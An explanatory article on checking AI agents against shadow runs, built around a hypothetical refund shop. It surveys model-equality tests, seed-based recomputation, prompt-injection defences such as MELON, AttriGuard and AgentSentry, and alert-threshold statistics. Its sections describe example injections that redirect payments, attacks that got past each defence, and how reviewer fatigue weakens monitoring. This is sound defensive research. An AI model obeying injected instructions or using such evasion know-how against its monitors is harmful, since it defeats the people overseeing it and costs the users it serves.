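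The shop can correct this by also running the shadow against itself and subtracting the average of the two self-variations:

```
corrected divergence = 0.40 − (0.48 + 0) / 2 = 0.16
```

With enough runs, this figure can't be negative, and it is zero only if the two agents give each answer at the same rate. If the shadow in the 400-message example also differed from itself 18% of the time, the excess would still be three points after the correction.

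The correction helps show whether two agents differ overall, but it is a poor reason to dismiss an individual alert. If the primary proposes an $800 refund in one run out of fifty, that refund counts as self-variation and the subtraction removes its effect from the comparison, but the customer who receives it still gets $720 too much. When a large payment triggers an alert, the reviewer should stop the payment whether or not the primary would propose it again. Running the primary ten more times on that message may help explain the error, since ten more proposals of $800 would suggest it wasn't a fluke.

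### Comparing many outputs at once

The corrected divergence is closely related to a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which compares two collections of outputs. It requires a kernel, a function k that scores the similarity of any two outputs. If p and p′ are different outputs from the primary, and s and s′ are different outputs from the shadow, then:

```
MMD = average k(p, p′) + average k(s, s′) − 2 × average k(p, s)
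```

If the agents behave alike, their outputs are as similar across the two collections as within each one, and the terms cancel. If the kernel is 1 when two refunds are equal and 0 otherwise, the agents in the last example score 0.52 + 1 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.32, which is twice the corrected divergence. Some researchers call this score the squared MMD. Other kernels allow for partial similarity between outputs, so the statistic also works for text.

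Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used it to check whether companies that sell access to a model run the version they advertise. A company can save money through quantization, which stores the model's numbers with less precision and may change its answers. The researchers' kernel lined up two texts from the beginning and counted the positions where they had the same token.

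A permutation test can then show whether the MMD is larger than chance would explain. The tester mixes the two collections, splits them again at random and recalculates the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. If only 2% of these splits produce an MMD as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The median detection rate for quantization and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark a text as machine-written) was 77.4% in simulations with 25 prompts, about ten answers to each, and a 5% false alarm rate. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per check. Eleven differed from the versions Meta had published, some by more than an entirely different model would have.

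Those services are now out of date, but the shop could use the same method to check whether its provider has quietly changed the refund agent's model. When staff approve the agent, the shop would save its answers to a set of prompts. It would then repeat the prompts every month and compare the new answers with the saved ones, so it wouldn't need to run a second agent.

Later results are less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that, for smaller models, the test's detection rate for quantization stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about what false alarms alone would produce. The same model could also produce quite different outputs on another provider's software, so the test may wrongly flag an honest provider. Moving an approved agent to a new host could cause a similar false alarm.

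*AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to an agent's choices between tools. Its kernel is 1 if two samples come from the same test situation and the agent made the same choice in both, and 0 otherwise. Because the number of possible choices is limited, enough samples will reveal any difference in how often the agent picks each one. To catch a change from $80 to $800, the shop would have to treat different refund ranges as different choices.

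With thousands of samples, a test that uses a text kernel would probably detect even a harmless difference, such as one agent opening its emails with "Hello" slightly more often than the other. The shop can avoid this by choosing a kernel that compares only amounts and recipients.

### Recomputing an output with the same seed

The strictest comparison removes almost all random variation by having a trusted machine use the approved model, the recorded input and the original seed to recalculate what the model should have written. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind, Token-DiFR, in *DiFR*. They were motivated partly by a software fault at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. The fault kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

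The trusted machine, called the verifier, calculates which token it would have chosen at each position in the recorded output, given the recorded tokens that came before. This is teacher forcing applied to single tokens, so an early mismatch doesn't spread through the rest of the text. The verifier can also process the whole output in one pass, which is faster than generating it again.

Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to every score and taking the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so the verifier can reproduce it:

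```
total(token) = model's score + temperature × noise

divergence   = total(verifier's choice) − total(recorded token)
```

If the tokens match, the divergence is 0. Suppose the verifier calculates totals of 5.20 for "80" and 3.00 for "800", but the recorded output contains "800". The divergence is 2.20, which is probably too large to come from rounding. If the recorded token were "40", with a total of 5.19, the divergence would be only 0.01, which a different batch size could easily cause. The verifier limits the effect of extreme values, averages the divergence over many tokens, and compares the average with what correctly configured machines normally produce.

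Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider followed the specification. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. A smaller loss of precision, in the memory that stores the model's earlier calculations, generally took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method also detected wrong seeds. It usually detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 and a simulated fault that affected 1% of tokens, but for one model the smallest of these changes were hard to detect when the trusted outputs came from different types of chip.

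The shared seed also makes the check harder to cheat. A simpler check measures how probable the recorded tokens are under the approved model, without reproducing the random draws. The researchers defeated it by running a quantized model and adjusting the temperature until the average probability looked right, but Token-DiFR still detected the change. A different model should be easier to detect than a quantized copy, although the main experiments changed only the settings of the approved model.

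The average divergence can miss tampering with a single payment. If an intruder changes "$80" to "$800" in one output, perhaps one token in several thousand has a high divergence, and the average barely changes. Karvonen and colleagues found that giving more weight to rare, large deviations helped with occasional faults, so the shop should look at the highest individual values as well as the average. It also has to check the request that reached the payment service, because an intruder could alter the payment and leave the log intact. The verifier needs to get the agent's instructions from a source that the intruder can't change. Otherwise it will reproduce the output of the altered instructions.

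A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and can detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens. But the provider has to save and send these records, and they don't prove that the model generated the text. A dishonest provider could write any reply it liked, run the correct model over it and submit genuine records.

Both methods require a copy of the model, so if the model is closed, only its owner or someone the owner trusts can run the check. With an open model, a shop can start with requests at temperature 0, which don't need a seed. This would expose an honest mistake in the settings, but a dishonest provider could run the correct model only for those requests.

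No version of this check can detect bad behaviour that the approved model itself produces. The verifier tests only whether the output came from the specified model, precision, settings and seed, not whether a refund was appropriate. If the approved agent pays $800 because of a vague policy or an instruction hidden in the customer's message, the verifier will repeat the same calculation on the same text, and the divergence will be close to 0. When the shop investigates the payment, this low divergence largely rules out a substituted model or a faulty server, so the cause is probably in the approved model, its instructions or the material it read.

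## Changing what the shadow sees to find out what caused an action

If the approved model itself proposed a bad payment, recomputing its output won't show why. The shop can learn more by running the model again with one part of its input changed, a method called counterfactual re-execution. If the model no longer proposes the payment, the changed part probably helped cause it.

Researchers have mainly used this method against prompt injections in material an agent retrieves while working. Suppose an employee of the shop tells the agent to read the message about order 4471 and refund the kettle if it arrived broken. The message describes a broken kettle but also contains a hidden instruction to send £400 to another account. The agent refunds £40 and then proposes the £400 transfer. An ordinary shadow reads the same message, so it may well propose the transfer too.

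The employee's request led to the refund, and the message only supplied the facts, but the message alone led to the transfer. A shadow can expose this difference in cause if it receives the message without the request, or the request with a weakened version of the message.

### Agreement as a warning sign

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) hides the user's task from the shadow but shows it everything the primary's tools have returned. A shadow that doesn't know about the employee's request has little reason to refund a kettle or pay anyone. If it still proposes the same tool call as the primary, the retrieved material was enough to produce that call. Agreement is therefore the warning sign, whereas disagreement is the warning sign when the shadow has the same input as the primary.

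Simply deleting the task doesn't work well, because a model that sees only a series of tool results may continue the series with arbitrary calls. MELON replaces the task with a neutral one, which is roughly to summarise the material and follow any instructions in it. It also combines all the tool results into one text and gives the shadow two worked examples. At each step, the software does the following:

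```
masked   = model(neutral task, all tool results so far)
cache    = cache + tool calls in masked

proposed = model(user's task, past actions, tool results)

for each call c in proposed:
    for each call h in cache:
        if similarity(c, h) > 0.8:
            raise an alert and stop the run
```

One sentence in the work's overview reverses this test, treating a large distance between the two runs as the sign of an attack. The algorithm and the experiments use high similarity as the sign, which is the only version that fits the reasoning.

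The software needs the cache because the two runs may reach the injected instruction at different times. The primary first refunds £40, as the employee asked. The shadow has no refund to make, so it may propose the £400 transfer immediately. If the software compared only the current step, it could miss the match, because the shadow might have moved on by the time the primary proposed the transfer. The cache keeps the shadow's earlier proposals, so the software can recognise the transfer when the primary proposes it.

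MELON raises an alert only when the primary proposes a tool call that matches one from the shadow, and it compares the two before the primary's call takes effect. Raising an alert whenever the shadow calls any tool would be simpler, but it would also flag cases where the primary ignores an injected instruction and carries on with the user's task, which happens often.

To calculate how similar two calls are, the software writes a short description of each and compares the descriptions' embeddings. An email's description includes only the recipients, while a payment's includes the recipient and the amount. Embeddings are poor at telling amounts apart, so unrelated payments may look alike. Here, that could cause false alarms but wouldn't hide an attack.

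### MELON's results

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. AgentDojo contained 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, and each attack case combined a user task with an attacker's task. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed every step the attacker wanted.

On GPT-4o, an older model, MELON reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 16.06% to 0.24%. For the most successful kind, the rate fell from 51.03% to 0.95%. The average fell from 15.78% to 0.95% on o3-mini and from 28.50% to 1.27% on Llama 3.3 70B.

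The defence also stopped some legitimate work. With no attack, GPT-4o completed 80.41% of the 97 user tasks on its own and 68.04% with MELON, a loss of 12 tasks. MELON raised false alarms on only nine tasks (9.28%), so some of the loss must have had another cause, perhaps ordinary variation between runs. Under attack, the average share of user tasks completed fell from 69.08% to 58.78%, partly because the software ends the run when it detects an injection.

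A defence that looks for suspicious text can interrupt even more work. When Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check retrieved material for injections, only 1.27% of attacks succeeded and the detector raised no false alarms on harmless tasks. But the agent completed only 20.83% of user tasks under attack, because the detector stopped runs in which the primary would have ignored the injection.

Zhu and colleagues argue that MELON's nine false alarms were legitimate security concerns, because in every case the user had asked the agent to follow unverified outside instructions, such as paying a bill stored in a file or completing the items on a to-do list. These requests are risky, but paying a bill is also an ordinary task for an agent. In the refund shop, a customer might write "please refund my £40". Because the shadow's neutral task includes following instructions in the material, it would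 probably propose the refund, and the software would stop a payment that the employee had requested.

### What MELON needs and what it misses

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers removed one part at a time and repeated the most successful attack on GPT-4o:

| Version | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.95% | 68.04% |
| No cache | 1.75% | 67.01% |
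| Task deleted instead of replaced | 2.70% | 69.07% |
| Text compared along with tool calls | 17.33% | 78.35% |

Comparing only tool calls made by far the largest difference. Two runs may describe the same £400 transfer in different words, and including those words in the comparison lowers their similarity below the threshold. The choice of neutral task mattered much less. With other tasks, such as checking grammar or translating the material, attack success stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%.

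The researchers also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across the three models. In 48 of them (72.73%), the attacker's goal required only a text response, such as persuading the user to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare. In another ten (15.15%), the primary already had some of the information the attack needed, while the shadow called tools to get it again, so their calls didn't match. In four cases the primary made up information instead of calling a tool, and in four it called a tool that didn't exist.

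These last 18 cases show how differences between runs can hide an attack. MELON relies on the two runs making similar calls when an injection succeeds, so random variation can also make it miss an attack. In an ordinary comparison, the same variation would cause a false alarm.

Zhu and colleagues call MELON "provable" because of an error bound for an extended version with many shadows. Each shadow receives a different neutral task, and the software averages the similarity scores. If harmless actions have an expected score of μ and the alert threshold is θ, the bound on the false alarm rate for n shadows is:

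```
false alarm rate ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)
```

A similar formula applies to missed attacks. The paper's example uses 100 shadows, a threshold of 0.5, and expected scores of 0.3 for harmless actions and 0.7 for malicious ones. These values give exp(−8), or about 0.00034, rather than the 0.00018 printed in the paper.

The larger problem is that the formula requires the shadows' errors to be independent. All 100 shadows would run the same model on the same retrieved material, so they would often make the same mistake. If the customer's message asks for a refund, most shadows might propose a refund whatever neutral task they received. The expected score for that harmless action would then exceed the threshold, and adding more shadows would make the false alarm more certain. The main experiments used one neutral task at a time, so they don't test the bound.

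### Weakening the instructions in retrieved material

AttriGuard, a defence by He and colleagues, again treats disagreement as the warning sign. The shadow is teacher-forced, so it sees the user's task and the primary's past actions, but it reads a version of the retrieved material that is less able to direct an agent. The shadow should still make any tool call that the user's task supports. If it doesn't make a call that the primary proposed, the original material was probably steering the primary, and the software blocks the call.

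He and colleagues define the effect they want to measure as a difference in log-probabilities:

```
control effect = log P(call | original material)
               − log P(call | weakened material)
```

Suppose the primary proposes the £400 transfer with a probability of 0.90 after reading the original message and 0.01 after reading the weakened one. The control effect is log(90) ≈ 4.5. For the £40 refund, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.90, which gives an effect of about 0.05. Companies that sell access to a model usually don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the model once on the weakened material and checks whether it still proposes the call.

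A separate language model weakens the material in up to three ways. It first turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences, because agents tend to treat them as tool calls. It then changes direct commands into neutral descriptions, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." The strongest setting also removes claims that one action must be done before another. The main experiments used only the first two changes.

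The rewriting should preserve facts such as the order number and the condition of the kettle, but sometimes loses them. So the primary still works from the original material, and only the shadow reads the rewritten version.

The software then checks each proposed call in three steps:

1. If the shadow didn't call the same tool, block the call.
2. If the shadow made the same call with the same arguments, apart from formatting, allow it.
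3. If only the arguments differ, ask a language model whether the call is still consistent with the user's task and the shadow's calls.

In the example, the shadow proposes the £40 refund but no transfer, so the software blocks the transfer at the first step. The software returns an empty result with a warning, and the agent can continue with the employee's request, whereas MELON would have ended the run.

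The judge's instructions define the shadow's actions as safe, so if an injection survives the rewriting and influences the shadow, the judge will approve the primary's matching call.

He and colleagues tested changes to the design on GPT-4.1-mini, using one kind of attack:

| Version | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 70.59% | 66.96% | 0.00% |
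| Only code-like structures rewritten | 76.47% | 69.57% | 12.17% |
| All three kinds of rewriting | 67.65% | 67.39% | 0.00% |
| No judge, so arguments must match exactly | 64.71% | 63.04% | 0.00% |
| No instruction to group independent calls | 67.65% | 64.35% | 0.43% |
| Primary also reads the rewritten material | 61.76% | 54.35% | 0.00% |

Neutralising commands was essential for security, since attacks succeeded 12.17% of the time without it. The judge and the original material mainly helped the agent finish its work. The instruction to group independent calls deals with differences in timing. If the primary looks up an order and a refund policy in one step, and the shadow leaves the policy until the next step, the software would wrongly block the policy lookup. The percentages for harmless tasks are consistent with a sample of only 34. One task would then change the result by about three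 percentage points, so the smaller differences in that column may be due to chance.

### How well AttriGuard resists attacks

None of the four standard attacks succeeded against AttriGuard on AgentDojo. The loss in completed tasks was about 3%, according to He and colleagues, but results varied between models. On harmless tasks, completion rose from 57.61% to 67.39% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 59.78% to 54.35% with Llama 3.3 70B. Before testing, the researchers removed 62 of the 944 attack cases because the attacker's goal involved only text or the user had let outside material determine the action.

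AttriGuard did worse on a second set of tests, Agent Security Bench, where between 17% and 52% of attacks still succeeded on average, depending on the model. He and colleagues attribute this to cases in which the user had requested the sensitive action, which AttriGuard allows by design.

Llama's largest loss on AgentDojo came in the travel tasks, where completion fell by roughly 20%. These tasks could require up to 18 tool calls, and each one had to survive its own test. If a legitimate call disappeared by chance 2% of the time, about 30% of tasks with 18 calls would have at least one wrongly blocked call:

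```
1 − 0.98^18 ≈ 0.30
```

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks overestimates its security, because a real attacker can change tactics after a failure. He and colleagues therefore gave an automated attacker a description of the defence, feedback from it, and up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. AttriGuard used its strongest rewriting. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacker succeeded in 6.56% of cases against AttriGuard and 81.97% against MELON, although both had stopped every fixed attack on the same cases. With 500 attempts, the success rate against MELON rose to 90.16%, while the rate against AttriGuard didn't change. On Llama, the attacker succeeded against AttriGuard in 9.84% of cases.

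These rates are based on few successes. The 6.56% is four cases out of 61, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 16%. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. Visiting a site for more information can be reasonable in many tasks, so the call still appeared after the rewriting had weakened the material.

### Four combinations of request and material

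*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes both the user's request and the retrieved material. The software pauses after each tool result and tests what the agent would do next under four conditions, without carrying out any of the proposed calls.

In two of the conditions, a fixed question replaces the user's request. It asks the model whether the material is trying to direct the agent, which passages do so, and what action they would cause. The software then removes those passages to make a cleaned version of the material. For the £400 transfer, the four runs might give these results:

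| | Original message | Cleaned message |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Proposes the transfer | Proposes no transfer |
| Fixed question | Reports the transfer | Reports no transfer |

The main test compares the columns. With the employee's request, the transfer disappears when the software removes the hidden instruction, so the transfer depended on that instruction. The fixed question provides a second check that the removed passages called for an action. The software raises an alert if removing them changes the result in both rows. With the employee's request, the £40 refund would appear for either version of the message, so this test wouldn't flag it.

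Two other rules cover attacks that develop over several steps. The first raises an alert if the influence of the request declines, or the influence of the material grows, over three consecutive steps. The second stores actions that the fixed question revealed earlier, much as MELON's cache does, and raises an alert if the primary later proposes one. The first rule can also react to a hidden instruction that hasn't yet affected the pending action, so its alerts don't prove that the instruction caused that action.

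After an alert, AgentSentry continues from the cleaned material. In 560 attacks on office tasks, the complete system finished 92.32% of the user tasks, while a version that detected the same attacks but stopped the run finished only 55.36%. No attack succeeded against either version. With cleaning disabled, 22.50% of attacks succeeded, because AgentSentry no longer had two versions of the material to compare.

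Zhang and colleagues used a newer version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases, and tested AgentSentry, MELON and AttriGuard on three models. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Harmless tasks with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.17% | 50.40% | 0% |
| MELON | 0.95% | 30.25% | 23.71% |
| AttriGuard | 4.15% | 72.29% | 25.77% |
| AgentSentry | 0.00% | 74.13% | 2.06% |

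AgentSentry also stopped every attack on the other two models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max, with false alarms on 5.15% and 4.12% of harmless tasks. No attack succeeded in 949 cases, but the true success rate could still be as high as 0.39%.

The older defences also did worse in this table than in their developers' tests. AttriGuard's average attack success rate was between 1.54% and 7.26% across the three models, compared with 0% there. MELON's false alarm rate on GPT-4o was 23.71%, compared with 9.28% there. Different test cases, model versions or settings could explain the gaps. Each team also tested its own defence against its competitors', so an independent comparison would be more convincing. AttriGuard's false alarm rate overstates the disruption, because the agent can continue after a blocked call. With AttriGuard, GPT-4o still completed 73.20% of harmless tasks, compared with 78.35%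 without any defence.

AgentSentry did less well on harder tests that Zhang and colleagues designed. In 96 longer tasks, where the injected material took effect after a delay or came from several sources, 11 attacks succeeded (11.46%). The rule about trends mattered much more here. In 48 of the tasks, the attack made the agent collect information it didn't need while every later action looked normal. Without the trend rule, 43 of these 48 attacks succeeded instead of 7.

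In another test, the researchers aimed attacks at particular parts of AgentSentry. Nineteen of these attacks worked on an undefended agent, and two also got past AgentSentry. The test also showed the benefit of looking for causes before cleaning anything. A version that cleaned the material every time the fixed question found an apparent instruction stopped about as many attacks, but it intervened in 21 of 36 harmless tasks, compared with 6 of 36 for the normal version.

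*ActGuard* (2026) narrows the search for a cause further. For each audit, the agent also produces a short list of tools it might use next. If the agent chooses a tool outside the list, the software searches the retrieved material for passages that favour that choice. If the tool is on the list, the software traces the call's arguments to their source, because an attacker could let the agent choose the refund tool as expected and alter only the account that receives the money.

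### Delegated decisions and harm through text

These defences work best when the user's request settles what the agent should do and the retrieved material only supplies details. If an employee tells the agent to do everything on a shared to-do list, anyone who can edit the list can add a payment. The user has authorised the agent to follow the list, so knowing that the list caused the payment doesn't show whether the payment is legitimate. MELON tends to raise a false alarm on such tasks even when the list is genuine. AttriGuard is more likely to allow a malicious item, because the user's task appears to support it. AttriGuard's stated scope excludes these cases.

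Many requests leave only part of a decision to the content the agent reads. He et al. give the example of a user who asks the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it isn't. The page may determine which of them gets the email. If the agent proposes an email to Carol, the page has had more influence than the user allowed, and AttriGuard is designed to block the call.

The refund shop delegates a lot if its agent answers customers without an employee's request. The agent's only standing task may be to handle complaints according to the refund policy. Each complaint is both outside material and a request for money, so MELON would probably flag many ordinary refunds. AttriGuard works better here because a weakened complaint still includes the broken kettle and the request for £40. But if the policy is as vague as "appropriate compensation", a demand for £400 could also remain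 after the rewriting.

Attacks that cause harm without a tool call are also hard to catch. An injected passage might lead the agent to recommend an overpriced replacement kettle to an employee who asked for advice. MELON doesn't compare the text the agent writes, and AttriGuard excludes such attacks from its scope. AgentSentry can help by cleaning the material before the agent writes its answer. In one travel-planning example, it removed an instruction hidden in hotel reviews, and the final answer no longer contained the attacker's recommendation.

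False information can cause a harmful action even if it contains no instruction. Both attacks that got past AgentSentry in the targeted test stated a wrong recipient as an ordinary fact, so AgentSentry found no command to remove. A customer's false report of a broken kettle would also stay in the message after AgentSentry had weakened or removed every instruction.

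## Turning differences into alerts

A comparison gives every run a score, and the shop has to decide which scores a person should look at. Suppose its agent handles 10,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. The comparison catches 90% of the harmful runs and has a false alarm rate of 5%, which sounds fairly accurate. At ten minutes' review per alert, a day looks like this:

```
true alerts   = 10 × 0.90       = 9
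false alerts  = 9,990 × 0.05    ≈ 500
share real    = 9 / 509         ≈ 1.8%
review time   = 509 × 10 min    ≈ 85 hours
```

The shop would need about eleven full-time reviewers to find nine harmful runs, and the tenth would raise no alert.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the same problem for software that looks for break-ins. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the event is. Its example is a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records. If the detector caught every break-in and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

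Catching more of the harmful runs hardly changes this. If the shop's comparison caught all ten, it would add one true alert to the 509, while halving the false alarm rate would remove 250 false ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one in 1,100 harmless runs.

### What reviewers do with too many alerts

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false. More recent evidence from security teams is consistent with this. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements at one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true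 attacks. Analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming by severity, or relying too heavily on the software's severity scores. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

Reviewers may also abandon the alerts. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes health data reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day. They missed important events, especially in smaller regions, and went back to inspecting the data by hand.

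An attacker can exploit this fatigue. Axelsson mentions old security lore that an intruder should try to get past an alarm during working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms are more likely to be lax if it goes off. Someone seeking a fraudulent refund could go further and first send the shop dozens of confusing but harmless complaints.

### Setting a budget for false alarms

The shop can set its alert threshold according to how much time its reviewers have. Two people with six hours each can review 72 alerts a day, so the false alarm rate has to stay below about 0.7%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) selects the threshold that detects the most harm among those that keep false alarms within the limit.

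In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) also measure detection at a fixed false alarm rate. They avoid the F1 score because it depends on how common harm is in the test set. With the same detection and false alarm rates, the shop's comparison would have an F1 score of 0.92 on a test set that was half harmful and 0.03 on its real traffic.

A tight budget can also stop a detector from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set detectors for failing agents to a 10% false alarm budget, and 25 of 48 test runs raised no alerts. The detectors sorted agents' behaviour into only a few levels of risk, and successful agent runs reached the highest level so often that alerting even at that level would have exceeded the budget. A shadow comparison that scores every run 0, 0.5 or 1 could easily have this problem. If 2% of harmless runs score 1, the shop can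 meet a 0.7% budget only by raising no alerts.

The false alarm budget has to apply to whole runs as well as single steps. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for agents that leak information, with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% per tool call. At least one false alarm occurred in 59% of runs. The figure would have been about 69% if false alarms were independent, but they clustered in the same runs. An operator who stopped the agent at every flag would interrupt most runs.

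### Different thresholds for different actions

A single alert threshold gives a difference in an email's wording the same weight as a difference in a large payment. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger monitoring when the stakes are high, when the action is irreversible, and when the agent has more freedom, such as a lasting memory or a free choice of tools. Its examples of irreversible actions include financial transfers and sent messages.

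Suppose 600 of the shop's 10,000 runs propose a refund above $200, and 8 of the 10 harmful runs are among them. The shop keeps the sensitive threshold for these and sets a much higher one for everything else:

| Runs | Harmless | False alarm rate | False alerts | Harmful runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund above $200 | 592 | 5% | 30 | 90% of 8 |
| Everything else | 9,398 | 0.1% | 9 | 30% of 2 |

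The reviewers now receive about 47 alerts a day and need eight hours instead of 85 to review them. About one in six is real. The shop catches roughly one fewer harmful run each day, but the ones it misses cost it less.

These figures hold only if the harm comes from large refunds. A customer who discovers the limit can ask for $199 several times, so the shop should also add up each customer's refunds and apply the sensitive threshold to the total.

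### Checking again before raising an alert

Some false alerts occur because the shadow happened to make an unusual choice. The shop can run the shadow twice more on the same input and alert a reviewer only if all three runs differ from the primary's action. Suppose 400 of the original 500 false alerts come from chance variation in the shadow and recur 20% of the time. The other 100 come from lasting differences between the two agents and always recur. A real error by the primary shows up again 90% of the time:

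```
false alerts  = 400 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 100   = 116
true alerts   = 9 × 0.9 × 0.9           ≈ 7.3
```

This removes three-quarters of the alerts, but a third repetition would remove only about 13 more false alerts, while true alerts would keep falling. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes a similar limit for surveillance systems that flag people who match several criteria. Requiring more matches cuts false flags very quickly, but eventually makes the system miss real targets.

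The shop should rerun the shadow rather than the primary. A second run of the primary would rarely repeat a fluke such as an $800 refund, so the software would usually discard the alert while the payment went ahead.

A third system can instead break the tie. The shop raises an alert if the third system agrees with the shadow and lets the payment proceed if it agrees with the primary. This works badly when the third system shares the primary's mistakes. If it repeats half of them, the shop dismisses four or five of the nine true alerts. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, recommends several supervisors that use different models, evidence or methods, but warns that they may rely on the same wrong information, so their agreement doesn't establish safety. Lu adds that for some actions the rules should require a stop without waiting for the supervisors to agree.

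It would be safer to use the third system to rank the alerts. Reviewers could start with the cases where it agreed with the shadow and sample the rest. *How we monitor internal coding agents* reports that OpenAI already checks every run several times with different monitors, including older models, although these monitors read transcripts and don't do the task themselves.

### Adding up small differences

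Some faults appear only as a change in how often the agents disagree. Suppose they normally disagree on 5% of runs because of self-variation, and an update by the model's provider raises the rate to 15%. Each disagreement may look harmless by itself.

The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of monitoring to work that Page published in 1954, and describes its aim as detecting a change quickly while limiting false alarms. In its simplest form, the rule is:

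```
S(n) = max(0, S(n−1) + x(n) − k)

raise an alarm when S(n) ≥ h
```

Here x(n) is 1 if the agents disagree on run n and 0 if they agree. The allowance k is 0.10, halfway between the normal rate and the rate the shop wants to detect, and the alarm level h is 2. Each disagreement therefore adds 0.9 to the total, and each agreement subtracts 0.1, though the total never falls below zero:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
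|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Agree | Differ | Agree | Agree | Differ | Agree | Differ |
| Total | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The seventh run raises an alarm. At the normal rate of 5%, the total tends to fall by 0.05 per run, so it usually stays near zero. At 15%, it tends to rise by 0.05 per run and reaches the alarm level after 29 runs on average. A steady rise of 0.05 would take about 2 / 0.05 = 40 runs, but the average is shorter because the total can't go below zero.

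However, an alarm level of 2 is too low for a busy shop. Three disagreements within ten runs are enough to reach it, and at the normal rate this happens by chance about once every 304 runs, or 33 times a day. Doubling the alarm level makes the rule far more useful:

| Alarm level | Average runs to detect a rise to 15% | Average runs between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 304 |
| 4 | 67 | About 5,300 |

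At 10,000 runs a day, 67 runs take about ten minutes, and the shop would get about two false alarms a day. These calculations assume that one disagreement doesn't make the next more likely, but a faulty batch of toasters could bring in many difficult complaints at once and set off the alarm.

The allowance also determines which changes the rule can detect reliably. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that most analyses of badly matched CUSUM rules assume that the total tends to rise after the change. If disagreement rose from 5% to only 8%, the shop's total would still tend to fall, so an alarm would depend on a chance cluster of disagreements and could take much longer.

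Alarm levels are harder to set for scores that can take many values. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that classic methods assume a known or simple pattern of normal results, which operators of generative AI often don't have. Recording only whether the two agents agree avoids part of this difficulty, but the operator still has to know how often they normally agree. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM alarms to agents and fits them on healthy runs only, so it doesn't need examples of past failures.

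Settings from one model may not work for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. The rule caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. The shop would need to measure normal disagreement again whenever it replaced either agent.

CUSUM also doesn't flag a single bad payment, because one $800 refund adds no more to the total than one oddly chosen lookup. It therefore supplements the thresholds on individual actions.

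### Command and monitor channels in aircraft

Aircraft engineers similarly combine a limit with a waiting time. In Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, a flight-control computer has two channels. The command channel calculates how far to move a control surface, such as the elevator on the tail, and sends the order. The monitoring channel makes its own calculation and compares the results. If the difference exceeds a limit for longer than a set confirmation time, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over.

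The confirmation time is necessary because the channels may read their sensors at slightly different moments. Suppose, for example, that the limit is 1 degree and the confirmation time is 0.2 seconds. In a sudden gust, the command channel might ask for 5 degrees while the monitoring channel still calculates 3. If they agree again after 0.03 seconds, nothing happens. If a failing processor keeps them 2 degrees apart, the computer disconnects after 0.2 seconds.

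A shadow can copy several features of this design. The monitoring channel calculates its own answer instead of judging the other channel's, and the limit allows for normal differences. The monitoring channel can disconnect the computer but can't steer with its own result. The engineers have also decided in advance what happens after a disconnection, whereas the refund shop may have no plan beyond emailing someone.

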